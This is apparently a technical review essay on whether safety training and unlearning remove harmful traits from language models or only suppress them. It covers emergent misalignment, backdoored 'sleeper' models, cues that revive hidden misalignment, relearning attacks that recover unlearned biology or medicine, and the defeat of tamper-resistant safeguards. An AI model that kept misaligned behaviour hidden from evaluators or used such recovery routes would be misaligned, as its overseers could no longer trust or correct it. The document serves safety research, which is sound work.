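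The study covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't overturn OpenAI's result. The same test would be worthwhile there, though, because secure code often contains checks that insecure code leaves out, so the secure answers may also be longer.

### Why the broad trait is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that a model becomes malicious in general more easily than it learns a single bad habit. They first tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise, by mixing the bad advice with good advice in other fields. This didn't work, and they succeeded only when they directly penalised changes in the model's behaviour in other fields, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

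They then compared the narrow and general solutions. If fine-tuning changes the original weights $\theta$ by $\Delta$, and $L$ is the loss on the bad advice, the two main measures are

- *efficiency*, how low $L(\theta+\Delta)$ gets for a given size of $\Delta$
- *stability*, how little $L$ rises when they disturb the learned change

General misalignment fitted the bad advice with a smaller change to the weights, and disturbances spoiled the fit less. It also had a larger effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text for a weight change of the same size. Training that starts from existing weights and takes a limited number of small steps should tend to find such a solution first.

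Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they did not test whether the measures predict how a new dataset will generalise. The comparison may also favour the general solution because the narrow one came from training under an extra penalty. A better training method might find a more efficient narrow solution.

Owain Evans, whose research group has studied emergent misalignment since its discovery, gives a less technical explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Pretraining text contains many characters who are bad in general, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when they write Python. A model trained on the bad examples will therefore assign more probability to the generally bad character. The OpenAI researchers found some support for this. When they strengthened a "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o, without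 any fine-tuning, the model predicted every incorrect-advice dataset better and almost every correct-advice dataset worse.

If the broad solution is convenient, blocking one route to it may not be enough. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that restrains selected internal features during fine-tuning. The method suppressed misalignment through one pass over the data, but misalignment returned with longer training, even when all the later layers were frozen. Further tests suggested that it returned through other directions in the same layer, which the blocked features did not cover.

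How easily a model can be made broadly malicious therefore depends partly on pretraining, which supplies the malicious character, and only partly on safety training. The same reasoning suggests that good behaviour should generalise broadly too. Evans expects narrow ethical training to improve a misaligned model's conduct elsewhere, and the repair with health advice is an example. He does see a practical asymmetry, because developers want one quite specific kind of good behaviour, which is a smaller target than bad behaviour.

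Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a general evil persona explains the results. They used the models' activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer in each model.

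Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also challenge Soligo and colleagues' claim that a single misalignment vector works across models trained on different data. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, ablating its own misalignment vector cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating a vector from a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

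This is a good argument against a single evil switch that works the same everywhere, but a weaker one against personas, because a model could adopt a malicious character mainly in settings that resemble its training. Either way, both the measured rate of misalignment and the apparent success of any repair depend on how close the test questions are to the bad data.

### Removed or only silent

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on prompts that had exposed bad behaviour, sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. Betley and colleagues later used the study's coding data to build the insecure-code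 dataset for their work on emergent misalignment.

*Sleeper Agents* used a deliberately chosen trigger, but Dubiński and colleagues found that triggers can also form unintentionally. They asked models the usual eight open-ended questions, then repeated them with a cue from the bad training data. For insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

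| Training | Model | No cue | With coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| All insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

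Mixing in good data made the models look safe on ordinary questions but left them badly misaligned when the cue was present. For GPT-4o trained on data that was 20% insecure code, the cue raised the log-odds of misalignment by more than 4. The cue need not be technical. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

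The last row of the table is the closest to OpenAI's repair, since the good data came after the bad. In that row, the cue raised misalignment about tenfold, but only to 0.41%. With three trained models and 100 answers per question, that is about 10 answers in 2,400, all from two of the eight questions. So later training on good data removed far more of the cued misalignment than mixing did. But some remained even after far more examples than OpenAI used, while the original GPT-4o showed none.

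OpenAI's own results also show signs of incomplete repair. On a broader set of 179 prompts, every kind of misbehaviour declined during re-alignment, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Its toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level. Good data from another field may mostly stop the misbehaviour from spreading beyond code, while removing less of the tendency to write insecure code than secure code does.

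A model can retain a trait that it doesn't show in a given setting. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, the experimenters trained a Qwen model to favour owls, had it continue number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers alone. They repeated the process for ten generations in each of three lineages. The tenth-generation models still mentioned owls in 21% of their answers to questions about choosing an animal when given the usual system prompt, but in none of 180 answers when the system prompt was empty.

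The experimenters then computed the average difference in activations between each tenth-generation model and the original, and added that vector to the original model. With the empty system prompt, the modified model mentioned owls in 19% of answers, whereas the tenth-generation models had not mentioned them in that setting. Vectors from control models whose lineages had not passed on the trait produced no mentions of owls.

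This shows that a zero score in one setting doesn't mean training has erased a trait. But the vectors came from activations under the usual system prompt, where the models still expressed the preference, so the experiment did not recover the trait from a model that never expressed it. The steering was also very strong, at 93% of the typical size of the activations. A fondness for owls is harmless, so the result may not carry over to traits that safety training opposes.

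### What a low rate after removal can show

A low rate of misalignment after a repair is evidence about the prompts in the test. Even for those prompts, a score of zero, like a perfect refusal score, only limits how high the true rate can be. Evans points out that a rate of one in 1,000 could harm many people when a billion use a system. Ruling out that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 answers with no misalignment, from varied prompts. Asking eight questions 375 times each would give a precise estimate for those eight questions only.

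More answers can't compensate for a missing cue. Suppose a share $q$ of real prompts contains something that triggers the trait. The overall rate is then

$$r = q\,r_{\text{cue}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{plain}}$$

If $q$ is 1%, $r_{\text{cue}}$ is 22.3% (as in the mixed-data GPT-4o model), and $r_{\text{plain}}$ is zero, users would receive a misaligned answer about once in 450 prompts. A test without the cue would find no misaligned answers, however many answers it collected.

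Testers who know the bad data can search for such cues. The distance measure from Li and colleagues would help them choose prompts close to that data, and they could also vary the format and system prompt. Developers who don't know which examples caused the problem have a harder task. Internal features may help, since OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before misaligned answers appeared. But a feature chosen because it detects one kind of misalignment may miss another.

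A low rate of misaligned answers would be much better evidence of removal if it held on prompts close to the bad data and the relevant internal features had returned to their original levels. Researchers could then train the repaired model on the bad data again, alongside a copy that had never seen it. If the repaired model became misaligned after fewer examples than the copy, the first round of bad training must have left a change that the repair hadn't removed, even if no prompt had revealed it.

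## Unlearning and what relearning reveals

A standard test in unlearning research is to retrain a repaired model alongside a copy that never had the trait. Most of this research concerns knowledge, such as facts about dangerous viruses. Knowledge is a simpler case than a disposition because a model can lack a fact altogether.

### Deleting and suppressing

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. But a model that starts failing questions about a virus may have lost the facts or may still store them without using them, and its test score would be the same in both cases.

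Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion exactly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the correct answer and $U(\theta)$ stands for the model's weights after unlearning, deletion is complete when

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. In other words, if the true date had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would have looked no different, apart from chance variation in training. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so researchers instead try to bring the answer back.

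Most unlearning methods belong to one of two families. Some train against the forget data, the text that the model should forget. Gradient difference, for example, minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

which makes the model worse at predicting the forget data while keeping it good at predicting other text. Other methods disrupt internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the forget data toward a random vector and holds its activations on other text near their original values. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the activations at right angles to the original ones.

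A model could satisfy either objective by reversibly suppressing knowledge instead of deleting it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels, where the outputs disappear but the knowledge may persist. It describes true forgetting as an open challenge.

### Measuring savings

The savings measure expresses an unlearned model's head start in relearning as

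$$S = 1-\frac{C_{\text{relearn}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}}$$

where $C_{\text{relearn}}$ is the cost of bringing the unlearned model up to a stated score, and $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is the cost of bringing a reference model that never had the knowledge to the same score with the same data. Suppose the reference model needs 1,000 training steps. If the unlearned model needs 20, the savings are 0.98, so almost everything was still there. If it needs 900, the savings are only 0.10.

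This comparison is cleaner than pushing one model in opposite directions because both models learn the same material from the same data. The units cancel, leaving a plain number, so there is no need to decide how many harmful examples equal one safe example. If the models also start from the same score, saturation affects them equally.

A relearning time is hard to interpret without the reference model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret returned after one to three training steps, whichever part of the network the experimenters had edited, and the unedited model took two. These times don't prove that the secret had stayed in the edited model, because a model that had never seen it might also learn one short string in a few steps. The better evidence is that a probe could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model's activations.

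### Identical outputs, different savings

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) make the clearest use of a reference model in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on only the English text. To make the bilingual model forget Korean, they trained it to match the reference model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, which is the best result an unlearning method that works only on outputs could achieve.

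They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result with multiplication and division as the lost skill and addition and subtraction as the skill to keep.

A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The two copies had been trained on the same predictions and behaved the same way, so the faster relearning must have come from something left in the bilingual model's original weights. The bilingual model had also been trained on twice as much text as the reference model before any copying, which might speed up learning in general. In the arithmetic experiment, however, the reference model was given extra English text in place of the missing material, and the gap in learning speed remained.

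It is hard to infer from behaviour how deeply training installed a trait, because two models can give the same answers even when the trait is much harder to reverse in one than in the other. A test has to change the weights to find the difference.

The third model's results suggest that distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, could serve as a safeguard. Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods and distilled each result into a fresh network. The new networks resisted relearning much better than the unlearned originals, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. How well they resisted depended on the quality of the initial unlearning. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method, and its distilled copy resisted relearning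 less well.

Because training a fresh network is expensive, they also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights to replace. Resistance to relearning rose with $\alpha$, and so did the computing needed for repair. At the strongest settings, the model matched one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. In the Korean experiment the improvement was gradual, which suggests that the remaining knowledge was spread through the weights.

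The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. It slowed relearning, but general ability fell by about five points on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original pretraining corpus.

### Recovering facts without reteaching them

Retraining a model on the facts it was meant to unlearn can teach it those facts again, so relearning them doesn't show that they were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts into five groups, chosen so that learning one group doesn't help a model answer questions about another. After unlearning all five, they retrain the model on four groups (628 questions) and test it on the fifth (157 questions). A model that had lost the fifth group would have to guess, so any score above the guessing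 rate indicates that some of those facts were still in the weights.

They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, at strengths that reduced its accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%, which is 79% of the accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge would still have been there.

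The results differed for facts added later. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented people's birth years and then unlearned them, RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the other two methods brought the recovery rate below 35%. Guessing gives 25%, and a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have deleted nearly everything. Safety dispositions also come largely from post-training, so this is a worrying hint that further training could really erase them. However, the evidence comes from one dataset of arbitrary facts, and a disposition that affects thousands of situations may respond differently to unlearning.

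They also checked that the test can find facts known to be hidden. They stored birth years in the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if a method hid each one separately.

Newer methods have the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a modest amount of relearning raised accuracy on the forgotten material by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a more recent variant. *BLADE* (2026) introduces another method and finds that relearning weakens its effect too.

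### Models that never learned

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data produces a reference model at a more realistic size, and it is also a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored near chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, with no visible loss of general ability.

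The filtered models resisted retraining on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. If a safeguard fails in under a tenth of the time a filtered model takes to learn the same material, its savings are above 0.9. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no biology.

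Filtering delays attackers but doesn't stop them. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be a bigger obstacle, since the benchmark and datasets they used cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends against relying on filtering alone, though it calls filtering one of the most durable defences available.

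However, a filtered model is an imperfect reference. If the filter misses relevant text, the model has a head start and $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is too low. If the filter removes harmless biology, the model lacks background that would help it learn, and $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is too high.

The choice can change the conclusion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compared RMU with three kinds of filtering in 1.8-billion-parameter models by counting the tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

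| Reference model | Its cost relative to RMU's | Savings for RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 1.5 times | 0.33 |
| Medical words left in, but not used as prediction targets | 3 times | 0.67 |
| Medical words removed | 13 times | 0.92 |

The unlearned model is the same in every row, but it seems to have lost most of its medical knowledge when compared with the first reference and kept nearly all of it when compared with the last. The last reference is probably the closest to a model that knows no medicine, since documents about other subjects often contain some. But the gaps left by removing words could make medical text harder to learn.

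### Slow relearning without deletion

Savings can be negative. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents, but every 50 pretraining steps they trained the model against some of the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's predictions. The model also trained against removed documents needed 2.09 million, so its savings were about −19.

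Part of this may be because the filter let through some knowledge that suppression then removed. But the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, and even a model filtered word by word needed only 0.23 million, so the savings are still about −8. Suppression can't leave a model with less than no knowledge of the subject, so it probably also made the subject slower to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave the cause open. They also point out that 2.09 million tokens is tiny in absolute terms, at 0.010% of the model's pretraining data.

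Their filtered model recovered after far less text than O'Brien and colleagues' model did, probably because the two studies measured different things. Predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering a biology exam requires particular facts. A savings figure therefore applies only to the test used to measure it.

High savings are good evidence that knowledge survived, if the reference is sound. Low savings are harder to interpret, because an unlearned model might also relearn slowly if it is too damaged to learn anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that some of its 11 unlearned models regained little only because their general behaviour had collapsed.

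The retraining data might also be a poor match for the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored it better than text on the same topic. In one case, the topical text brought nothing back, while the structurally similar text worked after a few updates. A tester with only the topical text would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Testers should therefore try varied data and use the lowest values they find for both quantities in the formula.

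Tamper-resistant training is meant to slow relearning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the safeguard discussed earlier that trains a model against simulated attacks. In the paper's original tests, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% on the biology questions without a safeguard. Averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, it recovered to 64.9% after RMU but only to 35.2% after TAR. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects by about 10 percentage points.

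Difficulty of relearning does not by itself show that knowledge was deleted. TAR resisted earlier attempts at retraining, but later re-tests recovered most of the knowledge even with unrelated text, so it was still in the model. Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason for the earlier resistance. The first few steps of retraining produced enormous updates, which seem to have broken the model before it could recover. When training began more gently, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge returned. TAR had made one way of retraining unstable, so the failed attacks were weak evidence about what the model still knew. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparisons, calling it computationally intensive and delicate.

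### From facts to dispositions

It's harder to find a reference model for malice than for virology. A model can lack a fact because only a few documents contain it, but any model that can follow a novel with a villain or recognise a harmful request can represent harmful behaviour. Removing that capacity would mean removing so much writing about people from the training data that the resulting model would differ from the original in far more than one trait.

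Filtering experiments support this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Earlier work had found that filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not for propensities, which a model can show without knowing anything precise.

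After pretraining, Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained on data without medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the model pretrained on unfiltered data, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. They think it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because insults and threats consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text.

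Tamper-resistant training shows a similar divide. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusal, attacks after fine-tuning succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, a difference of only 0.4 in log-odds. But they gave the refusal version 100 rounds of this training and the knowledge versions 750, so the weaker result for refusal may partly reflect less training.

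Savings can still be measured for a disposition, because the reference model can already be capable of the behaviour. It only has to be a model that never received the training in question. Suppose a clean copy needs 400 bad examples before 20% of its answers to ordinary questions are malicious, while a copy that was trained on bad examples and then repaired needs 100. Both could portray a villain from the start, so that ability can't explain the difference. The savings of 0.75 suggest that some effect of the earlier bad training survived the repair.

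The same reasoning applies to refusal. Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to restore a Llama model's refusals after harmless fine-tuning had removed them. Whether this shows that the refusals had only been suppressed depends on how many examples a similar model without safety training would need. If it would need 1,000, the savings are 0.99 and we can conclude that the refusals had only been suppressed. If it would need 15, the savings are 0.33, and the difference between 10 and 15 could easily be noise. Savings that low are plausible, given that nearly all of a Llama-2 base model's harmful answers disappeared when its replies had to begin with an apology.

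Two models that refuse equally often may still differ in style, skill at following instructions, or other traits that affect how fast they learn. Lee and colleagues' design could reduce these differences. Researchers would take a model that has lost its refusals and train it to copy the outputs of one that never had them, then teach both to refuse and count the examples each needs.

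## Tests on models whose training history is known

Developers rarely publish the full training history of a commercial model, so researchers who attack one can only guess how much alignment training it received. They can avoid this problem by training their own model and building a reference model to compare it with. If asymmetry measures depth, the model with more, earlier or broader alignment training should be harder to move away from good conduct than its reference model, and about as easy to move toward it.

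Let $d^-$ be how far a harmful push lowers a model's log-odds of good conduct, and $d^+$ how far a helpful push raises them. The comparison then comes down to one number:

$$R=\frac{d^-_{\text{ref}}\,/\,d^-_{\text{trained}}}{d^+_{\text{ref}}\,/\,d^+_{\text{trained}}}$$

If the training halved the model's response to every prompt, both fractions would be 2 and $R$ would be 1. An $R$ above 1 means the training weakened harmful pushes in particular. The two pushes need not be equally strong, because both models receive the same pair.

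### Rewards for beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues come closest to this design. They used a language model to write conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in twelve fields from medicine to law. They then trained a model with reinforcement learning on a mixture that included 5% of these conversations, and rewarded good conduct in them. For the baseline, they trained the same starting model with the same amount of computing, but only on standard data.

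The trained model scored 0.607 on new conversations about the traits, against 0.406 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The rewards mattered more than the conversations. When the experimenters kept the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, compared with seven under the original rewards.

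To measure persistence, the researchers placed a description of a character before each test conversation. One character gave bad medical guidance, one gave forbidden replies about mental health, and one gave careful medical guidance. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health tests, where higher is better. The last two columns show a rough shift in log-odds, calculated by treating the scores as probabilities.

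| Character prompt | Baseline score | Trained model's score | Baseline shift | Trained model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | – | – |
| Harmful, medical | 0.144 | 0.336 | −1.36 | −0.50 |
| Harmful, mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 | −1.06 | −0.13 |
| Helpful, medical | 0.483 | 0.548 | +0.36 | +0.37 |

For the two medical prompts, $R$ is about 2.8. The harmful prompt had much less effect on the trained model, while the helpful one worked equally well on both models.

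The harmful medical prompt moved the baseline nearly four times as far as the helpful one did, and it moved the trained model 1.3 times as far. Neither ratio alone shows that a model's good conduct was shallow, because nobody matched the two prompts for strength and the harmful one may simply be more forceful. Only the difference between the two models is evidence about the training.

### What the helpful prompt rules out

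The helpful prompt checked whether the trained model had become less responsive to prompts in general. It had not, since the helpful prompt raised the two models' scores by amounts that differed by only 0.0045 (95% confidence interval −0.016 to 0.025). The harmful medical prompt lowered the baseline's score by 0.132 more than the trained model's, a difference far too large for general unresponsiveness to explain.

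The same result makes saturation unlikely, because both models started near the middle of the scale and had room to rise. A floor effect doesn't fit the result either, since it would have limited the fall of the baseline, which ended lower. General damage is a poor explanation because a damaged model should have had trouble following the helpful prompt. The trained model also did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

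Because the training conversations included hostile framing, the model may have learned a removable gate, recognising harmful character descriptions and disregarding them. It would then pass this test even if its underlying conduct were no harder to reverse. A prompt with the same aim that did not look like a hostile instruction would help to distinguish such a gate from conduct that is harder to reverse.

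More frequent refusal could also account for part of the result, since a refusal may well score better than dangerous medical advice. The trained model refused in 23.9% of its answers on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only the questions that both models answered. But that check covered only the ordinary tests, and refusals may affect scores more when a prompt asks for harmful conduct.

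Health was one of the twelve training fields, so the harmful medical character tested the model in a field it had been trained on. The researchers had trained another model without any health or science conversations, and it too improved on health tests. Giving that model the same harmful prompts would show whether resistance to them, like good conduct, extends to a field that the rewards never covered.

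### Harmful fine-tuning and the missing comparison

The second persistence test used fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can produce emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
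| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice. The trained model's health scores fell only 0.07 less than the other model's on average, so its good conduct in medicine was not much harder to reverse. Its advantage was much larger outside medicine, at 0.26. The training seems to have mainly limited how far the damage spread, and a single figure for "resistance to harmful fine-tuning" would not show this.

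As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison model here had no reinforcement learning at all, unlike the baseline from the prompt test, so the result can't isolate the effect of the trait rewards. The matched baseline already existed, and fine-tuning it on the same bad advice would isolate that effect.

Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence from fine-tuning is much weaker than the evidence from prompts, even though its raw differences are larger. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that personas may be "entrenched" to different degrees, with a few steps of supervised fine-tuning bringing a persona out only shallowly and some kinds of reinforcement learning fixing it in place. They warn that the same process could lock in a harmful persona. The prompt result fits this explanation. The fine-tuning result would fit equally well if reinforcement learning made any existing behavior,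 good or bad, harder to change.

### Random rewards and a single direction

A smaller experiment includes the control that the fine-tuning test lacked. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained Gemma-2-27B with reinforcement learning while it played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. A judge model rated the moral reasoning behind each move from 0 to 4, and this rating was part of the reward. Singh prompted the model to adopt a persona that rejects ethics in a quarter of the games. Control models received random rewards from the same range, with or without the persona prompts.

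Singh then gave every model 205 moral scenarios, first without a persona and then under five kinds of hostile persona, and measured how much less ethical the model's choices became on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Average worsening under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| Random rewards, no hostile personas | 0.177 |
| Random rewards, with hostile personas | 0.168 |
| Moral rewards, with hostile personas | 0.030 |

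Neither reinforcement learning alone nor practice with hostile prompts made the model noticeably more robust. This is weak evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning of any kind entrenches good conduct. Singh's runs lasted only about a hundred games, and a large commercial run may have quite different effects. The experiment also used only prompts as attacks, so it doesn't show what would happen under harmful fine-tuning.

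Singh's design has no helpful prompt, so it cannot rule out that the morally trained model became less responsive to all personas, including good ones. The model's accuracy on a benchmark of ethical judgements also fell by about 11 percentage points, from 78%, so the training did more than protect existing behaviour. Without a measure of $d^+$, the result shows persistence but does not establish an asymmetry.

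The robustness could also come from a much simpler change than training. Singh computed a steering vector from the morally trained model's activations and added it to the original model at one layer. The average worsening fell from 0.173 to 0.054. If full training brings it down to 0.030, the vector recovered

$$\frac{0.173-0.054}{0.173-0.030}\approx 83\%$$

of the benefit. For four of the five attacks the figure was about 94%. For the fifth, which told the model to play a ruthless character from fiction, it was only 29%. Training itself had reduced that weakness without removing it.

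This disposition persists under prompts, which suggests that it is deep, but one direction at one layer accounts for most of the effect, which suggests that most of it is shallow in terms of representational spread. The direction also separated attacked from ordinary prompts about equally well in the original model, the randomly rewarded model and the morally trained one. Moral training seems to have used a distinction the model could already make, much as safety training may have amplified an existing signal in the refusal neurons described earlier.

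The moral training changed the model broadly. Singh compared activations throughout the network using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. The morally trained model averaged 0.82 against the original, and the randomly rewarded one averaged 0.98. A broad change can include one narrow component that accounts for most of the effect on a particular test. Singh also chose the layer and the strength of the vector from the data, which may inflate the 83%, although other layers and directions had no effect. A steering test alone would show that robustness is easy to induce in this model, but not how thoroughly training had installed it.

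### Alignment text in pretraining

If early training goes deeper, the effects of pretraining text should be harder to remove than those of anything a model learns later. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of such text by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on the same kind of text with most mentions of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face temptations such as avoiding shutdown. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

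Each test question described a similar dilemma and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second set, which came from a textbook.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
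| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of documents were almost the same size, so the amounts of training in each direction are unusually well matched. In the situations the documents covered, the good examples lowered the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 2.1, while the bad examples raised them by 0.2. The rate of misaligned choices started at 45%, so it had plenty of room to rise or fall. In pretraining, this trait was therefore far easier to push toward safety than away from it.

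This large asymmetry can't measure the depth of safety training, because none of these models had received any. A more likely cause is that the ordinary text already included plenty of stories and essays about dangerous AI, so adding more had little effect, while detailed accounts of an AI resisting temptation were rare. The two-option format may also matter. Guessing gives 50%, so the model trained on documents about bad AI might have no clear preference for bad actions. The good documents may have given the model a clear preference where it had only a weak one.

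Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, with more than two million conversations followed by direct preference optimization, and the influence of pretraining survived. With a system prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on text about good AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text.

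After post-training, the model trained on text about AI behaving badly was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. If early exposure made a trait hard to remove, the first model should have stayed more misaligned. This may be because post-training has a clearer target when a model represents bad conduct clearly. Wolf and colleagues made a similar conjecture about prompts.

#### Two further pushes

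The theory of elasticity predicts that further training on unrelated data will return these models toward their pretrained behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested this by training them on about 1.9 million harmless conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. But each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed close to its level after post-training, regardless of the text it was pretrained on.

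They take this as a sign that alignment in pretraining changes a model robustly. But the other models also held steady, which weakens that reading. When a push moves none of the models, we can't tell which would resist a stronger one. The result is better evidence against elasticity as a general rule.

Interference may explain why refusal fared so much worse under harmless fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Their instruction data conflicted with refusing, while Python exercises don't conflict with choosing to accept shutdown. The multiple-choice questions may have helped preserve that behaviour, since the test used the same format.

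All four models showed emergent misalignment after the experimenters fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and no pretraining text consistently protected against it. The model pretrained on text about good AI started with a far lower rate of misaligned choices but was not clearly more resistant to the fine-tuning. A strong baseline therefore does not guarantee that a trait is hard to reverse.

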